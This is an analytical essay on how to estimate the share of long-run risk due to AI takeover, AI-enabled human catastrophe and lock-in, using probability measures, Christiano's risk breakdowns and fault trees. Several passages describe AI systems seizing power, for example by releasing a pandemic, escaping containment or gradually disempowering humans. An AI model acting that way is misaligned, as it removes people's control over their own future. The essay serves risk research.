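# How much AI takeover, AI-enabled human catastrophe and lock-in each raise the risk of a bad long-run future

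## The three scenarios and what counts as a bad long-run outcome

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly discuss three ways the future could go wrong. In an AI takeover, AI systems take power from humans. In a human-caused catastrophe, people bring about a global disaster, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, perhaps with help from AI. In lock-in, AI makes a government, an institution or a set of values so stable that nobody ever manages to change it.

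To estimate how much each scenario raises the probability that humanity's future goes badly and stays bad, we need to know how likely the scenario is, how likely a bad outcome is if it happens, and how likely the same outcome is without it. A scenario can be frightening and even probable but add little to this probability, because humanity would usually recover from it or because the damage would have happened anyway. Much also depends on what "badly" means, and writers on the subject use it to mean at least four different outcomes.

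### Four bad endings

The broadest term in the literature is existential catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes over the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of it: the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves looks for something more exact. One of the definitions that Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers starts from the expected value of the future, E[V], which is the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Let X be the case in which humanity dies out at once and painlessly. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

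E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X]),

where α is some large fraction. In words, the event costs most of what immediate extinction would cost. Greaves suggests 90% for α and thinks 50% reasonable too, so the line is somewhat arbitrary. (Greaves leans towards a causal reading of "given C", so that an event does not count merely for being a symptom of trouble.)

Very different worlds can satisfy this formula, so the endings need separate names. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endings by whether humans survive, whether they can sustain a civilisation, and whether they have any say in its direction.

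Extinction means that no human being remains alive. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will stop supporting life, so Greaves counts only premature extinction. If intelligent, sentient successors took our place, human extinction might make the long-run future little worse. Greaves even allows that humanity could die out after a takeover by non-sentient AI without the result being a catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives.

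Irreversible collapse leaves survivors who can never again build a viable civilisation. But a society may remain collapsed for centuries and still recover. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. Delegating many decisions to machines does not count as long as people can still reverse this.

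A poor but stable future is the most loosely defined of the four. Humans survive, keep an advanced civilisation and may even run it, but life remains far worse than it could have been. Greaves gives two examples, an oppressive world regime under which most future people live miserably, and climate change so severe that the Earth supports far fewer people at any one time. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, questions whether attention should be limited to drastic losses, since smaller permanent ones also add up over a long future.

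These endings need not occur together, and the easiest to separate are losing control and losing comfort. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes as likely a future in which humanity survives and lives well on modest resources but never regains control. The argument is that keeping people comfortable would take so little of advanced AI systems' resources that even a slight regard for human welfare would be enough. Forethought counts a similar world as an existential catastrophe, one in which a superintelligent AI conserves humans much as humans have conserved giant pandas but the future otherwise has almost no value. One could accept both views, since the post is about how the survivors live and Forethought is considering what the rest of the future could have held.

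*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) goes further on the survivors' side, arguing that a handover to AI might make little difference to most people because almost no individual steers civilisation today. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales, also a philosopher at Oxford, uses "domination" for illegitimate power over people, "incapacitation" for the loss of people's ability to build good lives, and "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. The 2025 essay's argument has some merit, since a person can suffer disenfranchisement in this sense without incapacitation, and might hardly notice. But Bales also observes that disenfranchisement removes a safeguard, because people who care whether humanity continues currently make many of the decisions. That safeguard also benefits people who have never decided anything important.

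A catastrophe that kills billions of people would also not necessarily ruin the long-run future, so the death toll is a poor guide to the long-run outcome. The survivors might keep enough knowledge, organisation and productive capacity to rebuild, or they might lose those things for good.

### Three scenarios, and who holds power afterwards

In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human aims gain decisive power, either by seizing it or because people gradually hand it over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the standard motive, which is that systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world they fully control. Bales uses "takeover" only for active seizure. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that out-of-control systems impose on people, and does not assume that humans ought to keep power in all circumstances. A considered decision to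 share power with AI systems that do share human aims is not a takeover.

A human-caused catastrophe is a global disaster that people cause, deliberately or by mistake, with or without AI. Humans still hold whatever power remains afterward. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives the example of a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people.

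Lock-in means that a regime, an institution or a set of values becomes so stable that it is very unlikely ever to change. Unlike the other two scenarios, it is not defined by who ends up in charge, which could be a dictator, an elected world parliament or a population of AI systems. A takeover that lasts forever is therefore also a lock-in. Clarke and Whittlestone use the term neutrally, for important aspects of the world that stay fixed for an extremely long time.

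All of these are things that happen on the way. The four endings are where things finish. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this separation: an initial failure, its spread, the collapse of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover each need their own explanation, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. They also point out that a bad ending can arrive with no catastrophe before it, so the total probability is

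P(bad ending) = P(bad ending and catastrophe) + P(bad ending without catastrophe).

An analyst who looks only at disasters drops the last term, and with it the possibility that people lose control gradually and in comfort.

### Four hard cases

A dictatorship that rules the world through AI systems that obey every order can fit two of the three scenarios. The seizure of power is a global disaster that people caused, and if the regime can never fall, it is also a lock-in. It is not an AI takeover on the definition above, because the AI systems have no aims that conflict with the dictator's. Bales also treats a group of humans using AI to seize power as a separate case. Greaves describes a version called "Secret lock-in", in which AI makes a dictatorship permanent but only the inner circle knows, so a resistance movement keeps hoping. A dictatorship that collapsed after ten years would be only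 a human-caused catastrophe, while one that took power peacefully and lasted forever might be only a lock-in. Anyone who adds the risks of these two scenarios together double-counts the futures that fit both.

The dictator case also shows an ambiguity in the endings. For Bales, humanity keeps its franchise even under the whims of one human ruler, because a human still shapes civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify how influence must be spread among people for "meaningful agency" to exist. The dictator's world therefore might or might not count as permanent disempowerment, though most people would call it a bad future.

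If an AI system releases a pandemic as a step towards power and the plan works, this is a takeover, even though the virus and the death toll may be exactly those of a terrorist attack. Unlike survivors of a terrorist's pandemic, the survivors have an opponent when they try to rebuild. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast between power-seeking AI and nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. The three scenarios do not quite cover the case where the plan fails, a billion people die and the rest shut the system down. No AI holds decisive power, so there was no takeover, and the disaster counts as human-caused only in the sense that people built and deployed the system.

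A war between states in which AI does most of the fighting is usually a human-caused catastrophe rather than an AI takeover, although it can look like one. Governments choose the war, or at least the weapons. Clarke and Whittlestone describe how such a war might begin without any human decision, if automated border patrols fired on one another by mistake or a prediction system falsely warned of an imminent attack. Even then, the malfunctioning machines are not seeking power, and human governments still hold whatever is left at the end. The war becomes a takeover only if the weapons stop obeying and take control themselves. If the winner imposes an order that nobody can ever undo, the war has led to a lock-in.

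The last case is a permanent regime that governs well. It is plainly a lock-in, but whether it is a bad outcome depends on the measure. Suppose it delivers 40% of the value that people had expected from the future, counting extinction as zero. This 60% loss makes the regime an existential catastrophe if Greaves's α is 50%, but not if α is 90%. But a competent permanent government might well exceed expectations, since those included many futures of war, tyranny and extinction, and still fall far short of the best humanity could have reached. Greaves reports that Ord and Cotton-Barratt suggest the term "existential eucatastrophe" for events as good as existential catastrophes are bad, and some lock-ins might qualify.

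### When the definition gives the answer

If AI takeover means that humans permanently lose control, and permanent loss of control counts as a bad long-run outcome, then takeover leads to a bad outcome by definition. The probability of a bad outcome given takeover is then 100%, and no experiment or forecast could change it.

Some definitions come close to this. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes takeover as the seizure of society by AI systems that then either drive humanity extinct or build a world undesirable from a human perspective, so the bad result is part of the description. Carlsmith makes the badness of the outcome a separate premise. The fifth premise of the argument is that AI systems permanently disempower more or less all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, so one can accept the fifth and dispute the sixth.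 Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists some grounds for doing so: adding happy people who would otherwise never have existed may not make the world better, our descendants might have suffered, and the beings that replace us might be wiser and more numerous. These are claims about value, and better forecasting of AI would not settle them.

The definition of a bad outcome can greatly change the estimated risk from a takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that four takeovers in five are permanent, that the fifth does no lasting harm, and that half of the permanent ones leave humans comfortable in a flourishing world. A takeover then leads to a bad outcome 80% of the time if permanent loss of control counts as bad, but only 40% of the time if just extinction and lasting misery count.

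Lock-in has a milder form of the same problem, since it is permanent by definition and only the quality of what becomes permanent remains in question. Human-caused catastrophe hardly has this problem, because calling an event a pandemic, for example, doesn't settle whether civilisation recovers. Anyone comparing the three carelessly will therefore rank takeover and lock-in above catastrophe before looking at the evidence. Judging all three against the same outcome, defined without reference to any of them, avoids this. Extinction is one suitable outcome, and "a lasting future far worse than was achievable" is another, though it requires some hard judgements about value.

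### One blow or many

Ord's account of existential catastrophe requires "a single decisive event". A forum post, *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, questions whether the catastrophe has to be a specific event, or even look catastrophic. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, develops this doubt by distinguishing two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from many AI systems wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

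Kasirzadeh's illustration is a "perfect storm" set in 2040. Fake media have degraded public debate, household devices are open to attack, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can no longer coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. The world economy survived COVID-19, so that example does little to show that a collapse would be permanent.

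Accumulation describes how the harm arrives, so it is not a fourth scenario. Bales's polycrisis paper, which follows a similar cluster of interacting harms, shows where accumulation can lead. A few people may come to hold so much of the wealth and weapons that they keep power indefinitely, which is lock-in. Competing companies and governments may delegate so much to AI that humans lose control, which is takeover by gradual transfer if the systems in charge do not share human aims. Or a weakened society may fail to stop an AI power grab that a healthy one would have defeated. Kasirzadeh's storm, which includes blackouts and wars between states, belongs with human-caused catastrophe, provided that people launched the attack on the power grids.

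## What it means for a scenario to raise the probability of a bad outcome

Let S be a scenario, such as an AI takeover, and let B be a bad long-run outcome. B can be any one of the four endings, or all of them together, as long as it means the same thing throughout a calculation. P(B given S) is the probability of a bad outcome in futures where the scenario happens, and P(B given not S) is its probability in futures where it doesn't. The gap between them is the scenario's effect strength:

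effect strength = P(B given S) − P(B given not S).

One could also divide the two probabilities, which gives a ratio such as "four times as likely". Neither number depends on how probable the scenario is. To find how much of the total risk comes from the scenario, we have to bring its probability in:

contribution = P(S) × effect strength.

There is a simpler way to write this. Every future either contains the scenario or doesn't, so

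P(B) = P(S) × P(B given S) + [1 − P(S)] × P(B given not S).

Collecting the terms in P(S) gives

P(B) = P(B given not S) + P(S) × [P(B given S) − P(B given not S)].

The last term is the contribution, and therefore

contribution = P(B) − P(B given not S).

In words, it is the total risk minus the risk in futures without the scenario. Epidemiologists use the same quantity to work out how much of a disease is due to smoking or obesity. They usually divide it by the total risk and call the result the population attributable fraction, which is the subject of Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*

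### A likely scenario that matters little

Suppose that the total risk of a bad outcome is 26%, and compare an AI takeover with a human-caused catastrophe. The figures are invented.

| | AI takeover | Human-caused catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 10% | 30% |
| Probability of a bad outcome if it happens | 80% | 30% |
| Probability of a bad outcome if it doesn't | 20% | about 24.3% |
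| Ratio | 4 | about 1.2 |
| Effect strength | 60 points | about 5.7 points |
| Contribution | 6 points | about 1.7 points |

Both columns are consistent with the total risk of 26%. For the takeover, 10% × 80% + 90% × 20% = 26%. Futures with the catastrophe account for 30% × 30% = 9 percentage points of the total, so the other 17 points must come from the 70% of futures without it. The risk in those futures is therefore 17/70, or about 24.3%.

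The catastrophe is three times as likely as the takeover but adds less than a third as much to the probability of a bad future. Counting the bad futures in which each scenario occurs would reverse this ranking, because 9% of all futures contain a catastrophe and end badly, compared with 8% for a takeover. But about 7.3 of those 9 percentage points would remain if futures with a catastrophe were only as likely to end badly as futures without one. The same adjustment for the takeover would leave 2 of its 8 points.

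The contribution also depends on how broadly one defines the scenario. In Levine's extreme example, if we treat being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, it accounts for 100% of cases, but we learn nothing about the cause. Suppose an analyst widens "takeover" to include milder losses of control, which make up another 10% of futures and end badly 40% of the time. The wider scenario has a probability of 20% and ends badly 60% of the time, while the remaining futures end badly 17.5% of the time. Its effect strength is only 42.5 points, but its contribution has risen from 6 points to 8.5, even though only the definition has changed.

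### Why subtract rather than divide?

Philosophers have proposed many ways to measure how strongly a cause promotes its effect. Fitelson and Hitchcock (2011), in *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength*, surveyed the proposals and tried to say exactly what each one measures. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, argued that the plain difference in probability (effect strength) should be the default.

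Sprenger argues against ratios partly because they stay the same when an irrelevant effect is added. If a painkiller makes headache relief three times as likely and does nothing to cholesterol, it also makes "headache relief and lower cholesterol" three times as likely. Going by the ratio, a doctor might think the drug works as well on both symptoms as on the headache alone. The difference in probability shrinks when we add the irrelevant symptom, as it should. Another advantage of the difference is that it treats causing and preventing alike, so a scenario that adds 60 percentage points to the probability of a bad outcome takes 60 points from the probability of avoiding one.

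The difference is also more practical for comparing risks, because multiplying it by P(S) gives a share of the total risk. A ratio can't be used this way without the baseline probability. A scenario that makes extinction ten times as likely may add almost nothing to the total if the chance of extinction was one in a million to begin with.

Effect strengths also multiply along a chain of causes. If a war raises the probability of civilisational collapse by 50 percentage points, and collapse raises the probability of extinction by 20 points, then the war raises the probability of extinction by 10 points. Sprenger's rule applies only if the war can cause extinction solely through collapse. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, has diagrammed such chains, from dangerous research through a harmful event and a collapse to an existential catastrophe. The diagrams include paths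 that skip steps, since some events could kill everyone without a distinct period of collapse. Multiplying along the main chain leaves out the risk from these paths.

The difference does have one awkward feature. If a bad outcome is 90% likely anyway, no scenario can have an effect strength above 10 points, even one that always ends in ruin. So a pessimist about everything has to give AI takeover a small effect strength. A measure from the psychologist Patricia Cheng, one of those in Sprenger's comparison, avoids this by dividing the difference by 1 − P(B given not S). In the pessimist's case it gives 100%. In the example above it gives 75% for the takeover, roughly the share of otherwise good futures that a takeover would spoil. That seems to me*—*

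though Sprenger would still prefer the plain difference*—*the better number for asking how dangerous a takeover is in itself, while effect strength is the better one for deciding what to prevent.

### When the gap is not a cause

The formulas so far compare futures that contain the scenario with futures that don't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For instance, poor international coordination could make both a catastrophe and a bad outcome more likely.

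Suppose there is an even chance that governments coordinate badly. If they do, a catastrophe and a bad long-run outcome each have a 40% probability. If they coordinate well, each has a 10% probability. Suppose also that the catastrophe has no effect on the long-run outcome. Four in five catastrophes happen in badly coordinated worlds, so the probability of a bad outcome is 34% given a catastrophe (80% × 40% + 20% × 10%) and 22% without one. The formulas therefore give an effect strength of 12 percentage points and a contribution of 3, even though preventing the catastrophe would not make a bad outcome less likely.

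The gap will instead understate the harm if the societies most exposed to a scenario are also the best at recovering from it. Sometimes the supposed effect is really the cause. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* warns, for example, that a careless calculation could attribute heart disease to visits to the doctor.

A gap of this kind may still be useful as evidence. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their estimates of the risk by 2100. An event can change such estimates a lot without doing any harm itself. Ord makes the same distinction for climate change. Cutting emissions lowered the risk, whereas learning that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than scientists had feared only showed that the risk had been lower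 all along.

To get at causes, Sprenger imagines an intervention, which sets the supposed cause from outside and so cuts its links to whatever normally produces it. Ice cream sales and visits to the swimming pool rise together on hot days. But if the pool closes for repairs, the lack of visitors tells us nothing about the weather or about ice cream. For a scenario, the corresponding quantity is

causal contribution = P(B) − P(B if S were prevented).

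Preventing a scenario changes only the futures in which it would have happened. Its causal contribution is therefore P(S) multiplied by the difference between how often those futures end badly with the scenario and how often they would without it. In the coordination example, they end badly 34% of the time either way, so the contribution is zero.

### Preventing one disaster and getting another

The takeover with a 10% probability contributed 6 points on the assumption that, if someone prevented it, those futures would have the same 20% chance of a bad outcome as all the others. But if governments prevented it by putting every advanced AI system under one ruler's command, the ruler might set up a dictatorship just as likely to end badly as the takeover. If that happened in half of the cases, those futures would end badly 50% of the time. Preventing the takeover would then lower total risk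 only from 26% to 23%, so the takeover's contribution would be 3 points. If a dictatorship always followed and always ended badly, preventing the takeover would raise total risk to 28%.

Sprenger discusses a standard philosophical case with this structure. An assassin poisons the king's wine, and a reliable second assassin is waiting to shoot the king if he doesn't drink it. The king drinks the wine and the poison kills him, but it made almost no difference to whether he died, so its effect strength is about zero. The poison counts as a strong cause under some measures of causal strength, which use only P(B given S). Those measures may be right for assigning blame, but they are wrong for deciding whether removing the poison will save the king.

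A real policy question of this type is whether to delay superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. Answering it requires comparing the risk that delay removes with the risk it adds. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that each year of delay would cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point, because researchers would have longer to work out how to make such systems safe. But delay would also leave people exposed for longer to other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect them from. If the only other dangers were natural ones such as asteroids, a year's delay would add about 0.0001 percentage points of risk, and waiting would clearly be worthwhile. Engineered pathogens and other new technologies could add far more. On McAleese's figures, delay would increase the total risk if these other dangers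 added more than about one point a year. McAleese admits that the one-point figure is very uncertain.

"If S were prevented" is also incomplete unless we specify how. Levine makes this point about obesity. Persuading people to eat better and exercise, mass liposuction, and a disaster that left everyone thin would each affect death rates differently. Similarly, a takeover might fail to happen because researchers learned to build trustworthy systems, because governments banned advanced AI, or because a war destroyed the factories that make the chips. The remaining risks would be very different in each case. A treaty that prevented takeover might also reduce the risk of war, and would then lower the risk of a bad outcome by more than takeover contributed to it.

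### Factors that are not themselves catastrophes

In *The Precipice*, Ord calls anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe an "existential risk factor" and anything that reduces it a "security factor". His main example of a risk factor is a war between great powers. Such a war could leave humanity's prospects intact, so it need not be an existential catastrophe itself, but it could make other dangers worse by wrecking cooperation and encouraging countries to build new weapons.

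On the 80,000 Hours podcast, in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *#72* (2020), Ord explained that a risk factor can be measured by how far total existential risk would fall without it. He guessed that guaranteeing no great-power war for the next century would cut the total by about a tenth. That reduction is the causal contribution of great-power war, and the same measure can be used for asteroids. Someone working for peace might reduce existential risk more than someone tracking asteroids, although only the asteroid could be the catastrophe itself. Removing two risk factors together may reduce the total by less than the sum of their separate reductions, so adding up the contributions of several scenarios may overstate their combined effect.

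The button test distinguishes a risk factor from the catastrophe it makes more likely. Abolishing war would change the chance of a later extinction, but preventing the extinction would not undo the war. Conditional probabilities don't show this asymmetry, because if a factor makes a catastrophe more probable, the catastrophe also makes the factor more probable. A forum post, *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, doubts for this reason that the distinction means much. It argues more convincingly that one thing can be both a risk and a risk factor, as climate change may be. The calculation still works in that case, since the same test applies to either.

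How much a factor matters depends heavily on the size of the risks it affects. Ord considers a one-in-20 chance of extreme climate change that would make another risk ten times as great. If that risk is extinction from a natural pandemic, which Ord puts at about one in 10,000 per century, the possibility of extreme climate change adds less than one in 20,000 to it. By contrast, a factor that increased a 10% risk by a tenth would add one percentage point. Ord therefore thinks ordinary climate change could matter more by straining governments that face the largest risks than through a combination of two rare disasters.

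Many factors also come in degrees. International tension has no obvious zero, unlike a particular war, which can be prevented, so anyone estimating its effect has to specify which two levels they are comparing. Sprenger makes the same point about beer and obesity: the effect depends on whether we compare three pints a day with two or five with none. Ord also worries that almost anything good for society, such as better education, could count as a security factor. People might then relabel the work they already wanted to do. Asking how much a factor contributes gives some protection against this, but only if the answer is more than a guess.

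### Counting how bad the outcomes are

All of these measures treat B as something that either happens or doesn't, so if its definition includes both extinction and a disappointing but tolerable future, they count the two equally. The usual remedy is to multiply probability by severity, as *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* does when it defines the risk from a threat. Probability alone is enough only when all the outcomes are equally severe. In the podcast interview, Ord applies the same reasoning to lost potential, saying that an event that halved humanity's potential would be half as bad as an outright existential catastrophe.

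With V for the value of the future, as before, the weighted version of contribution is

expected loss from S = E[V if S were prevented] − E[V].

Ranking scenarios by how much they reduce the future's expected value can give a different order from ranking them by how much they raise the probability of a bad outcome. Suppose that a lock-in and a human-caused catastrophe each have a probability of 10%, and that without them the future would keep its full value. The lock-in leads to a poor but stable future 60% of the time, and that future has half the value it could have had. The catastrophe leads to extinction 40% of the time. The lock-in adds 6 percentage points to the probability of a bad outcome and the catastrophe adds 4, but the lock-in reduces the future's expected value by 3% and the catastrophe reduces it by 4%. The order changes because extinction is twice as bad as the poor future,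 while the lock-in is only one and a half times as likely to produce a bad outcome.

A scenario that raises the probability of a bad outcome can still be helpful overall once outcomes are weighted by how bad they are. Imagine a world with a 20% chance of extinction and no other danger. A permanent global regime would remove that danger, but it would have a 30% chance of settling into a future with half the value it could have had. The regime raises the probability of a bad outcome from 20% to 30%, but it lowers the expected loss from 20% to 15% of the future's potential value.

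The opposite can happen if some futures are worse than extinction. A regime under which most people lived in lasting misery could have negative value, so that even a small chance of it would outweigh a larger chance of everyone dying.

Weighting by value also removes the need for a cut-off like the α in Greaves's definition, since a 60% loss counts as a 60% loss. But it requires deciding how much worse extinction is than a comfortable life under a government that can never fall, and people who agree on every probability may still disagree about that.

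## How estimates for single scenarios are combined

A 10% chance of an AI takeover and a 30% chance of a human-caused catastrophe add up to a 40% chance of one or the other only if the two never happen in the same future. To combine separate estimates, analysts divide the bad futures into parts that can't overlap, correct for the overlap, or multiply probabilities along a chain of events. Some use a diagram instead of numbers, with arrows labelled "strong", "medium" or "weak".

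### Dividing up the bad futures

If every bad future belongs to exactly one part, the total is a plain sum:

P(bad outcome) = P(part 1) + P(part 2) + P(part 3) + …

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, published a breakdown of this kind in 2023. He defined the bad outcome as humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and put its probability at 46%.

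Takeover made up 22 points of the total. Of these, 15 were for takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 7 were for cases where those systems don't take over but build smarter ones that do. Christiano also gave a 20% chance that most people die within the ten years. Takeover deaths accounted for 11 of those points and were already counted, so only the other 9, for deaths from causes such as a more destructive war, went into the sum. The last 15 points covered every other irreversible mistake, including a permanent dystopia and unwise commitments.

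Preventing one of the parts could reduce the total risk by less than that part's share. For example, futures saved from a takeover could still end badly in another way. If they did so as often as the other futures without a takeover, about 31% of them (24 in 78) would end badly. The table shows this calculation for each part.

| Part | Share of all futures | Risk in the remaining futures | Contribution |
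|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 30.8% | 15.2 points |
| Most people die for other reasons | 9% | 40.7% | 5.3 points |
| Other irreversible mistakes | 15% | 36.5% | 9.5 points |

The shares add up to 46 points but the contributions to only 30, because each row assumes that the other two dangers remain.

A breakdown like this also depends on its parts matching the outcome being estimated. Christiano's 9% is the chance that most people die, but the sum counts it as the chance of extinction. Christiano later acknowledged treating the two as roughly equal without being sure that they are. If the survivors of some of those disasters would recover, the total is too high. One reader also pointed out that the breakdown omits futures that are neither good nor irreversible, such as one in which a dictator might rule for a thousand years and then fall.

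Christiano told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said an estimate might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The breakdown is therefore too noisy to rank takeover (22%) above other irreversible mistakes (15%), though it can support the claim that takeover is a large part of the risk but not all of it.

In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a much nearer date for takeover. Opening a series of lectures in Toronto, Christiano said the risk of a takeover within three years was high, and "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Christiano added that government action to slow development would lower the risk but leave it exceptionally high. A takeover here means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and that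 anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports from the same lectures that Christiano saw meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months. When Patel asked for a number in an interview a week later (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano said the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) says that one reason for the change of view was the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

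The 22% and 50% estimates aren't directly comparable, because the 22% allowed for people's efforts to prevent a takeover, while the 50% assumes development at full speed. A closer comparison is Christiano's 2023 estimate of about 50% for a takeover by human-built systems if nobody tried to avoid one, though that condition is also slightly different. The clearest change between the estimates is in the timing.

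Raising the takeover estimate to 50% in the 2023 breakdown would reduce the share of futures without a takeover from 78% to 50%. If the risk within those futures stays at 31%, they add about 15 points, and the total risk is 65%. Leaving the other parts at 9 and 15 points would instead give 74%. It is easy to forget to adjust them, particularly when the new number comes from a news story about one scenario.

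### Scenarios that overlap

The three scenarios in this comparison do overlap. A permanent dictatorship that came to power through a war is both a human-caused catastrophe and a lock-in. For two scenarios, the correction is to subtract the futures that contain both:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

For three scenarios, one adds their individual probabilities, subtracts the probability of each pair occurring together, and adds back the probability of all three occurring together, because the subtraction removed it once too often. This method, called inclusion-exclusion, is always correct, but it requires the probability of every combination. Hardly anyone who estimates the chance of a takeover also estimates the chance of a takeover together with a war.

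If the scenarios are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the single probabilities are enough:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃).

If the probabilities are 10% for takeover, 30% for catastrophe and 20% for lock-in, and the three are independent, the product rule puts the chance that at least one happens at 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 49.6%. Adding them up gives 60%. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 30%, if takeover and lock-in happen only in futures that also contain a catastrophe, to 60%, if no two scenarios ever happen together. To combine the chances of a bad outcome instead, each event in the formula has to be that a scenario happens and the future goes badly.

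The scenarios are unlikely to be independent, because they share causes. Suppose there is an even chance of an intense arms race, and each of three scenarios has a 50% probability if there is a race and 10% if there isn't. Suppose also that the scenarios are independent once we know whether there is a race. Each then has an overall probability of 30%.

| | Assuming independence | With the shared cause |
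|---|---|---|
| At least one scenario happens | 65.7% | 57.3% |
| All three happen | 2.7% | 6.3% |

Because the scenarios share a cause, they are more likely to occur together or not at all. Multiplying the 30% figures as if the scenarios were independent will therefore overstate the chance of at least one disaster and understate the chance of several at once, which may be the hardest case to recover from.

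The error goes the other way when scenarios exclude each other, and the product rule understates the combined risk. A human dictator and a hostile AI can't both hold decisive power over the world at the same time, so if whichever comes first is permanent, only one of them can happen. If AI takeover then has a probability of 10% and human dictatorship 20%, the chance of one or the other is 30%, but the product rule gives 28%.

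There is a version of the product rule that needs no independence at all. Each p must then be the probability of a scenario given that none of the earlier ones has happened. This is the natural way to add up risk over time. If the risk of takeover were 10% in every year that humans were still in charge, the risk over three years would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. (Christiano didn't say that the risk would stay level, and expected much of it to come after the first year.)

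Even this gives the wrong answer if the 10% is an average over several possible levels of risk. Suppose there are even odds that safe AI is easy to build and the annual risk is zero, or that it is hard and the annual risk is 20%. The first year's risk is then 10%. Compounding 10% over ten years gives 65%, but the right answer is half of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 45%, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that safe AI is easy to build. The shared cause here is how hard safe AI is to build, which nobody knows yet.

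Sienicki and Sienicki sketch separate scores for AI systems that pursue the wrong aims, human misuse, failures inside organisations and competitive pressure. They don't specify a function for combining these scores, and so give no total, because the risks can interact. For example, competition can weaken safeguards, and misuse can involve autonomous systems.

### Chains and fault trees

The methods so far take the probability of each scenario as given. To arrive at one, analysts often break the scenario into steps that must all happen. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, for example, is a chain of premises. The formula is

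P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The probability of each step in a chain should be estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. This condition is easy to forget, and leaving it out makes the risk look too small when the steps share a cause. Suppose that a dangerous AI system must be built and then deployed, and that each step has a 90% probability if the system is profitable and a 10% probability if it isn't. If the chance that it is profitable is 50%, each step has a 50% probability overall, and multiplying the two gives 25%. The correct figure is 41%, the average of 81% (90% × 90%) and 1% (10% × 10%).

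Treating the steps as independent can cause a larger error in a longer chain. Six steps with a probability of 80% each have a combined probability of 26% if they are independent, but 80% if they either all happen or all fail to happen. A chain also covers only one route to the outcome, so even a perfect calculation gives a lower limit for the total risk.

Christiano's remarks in the Patel interview contain a short chain of this kind. If developers don't slow down, Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and a risk of takeover significantly above 10%. If a takeover that soon would need superintelligence, the chance of takeover given superintelligence must be well over 30%. Dividing the overall figure of about 10% by one in three would be wrong, because that figure allows for the possibility that developers do slow down.

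Fault trees, which engineers have long used to study nuclear power plants, extend the method to several routes. The accident is at the top of the tree, and the events that could lead to it branch out below. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it can dominate the world.

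In their model, catastrophe requires six conditions. It must be possible for an AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself, somebody must build such an AI, and containment must fail. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals must also fail, the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. Lower layers divide these conditions further, and many branches include an "other" category for routes nobody has thought of.

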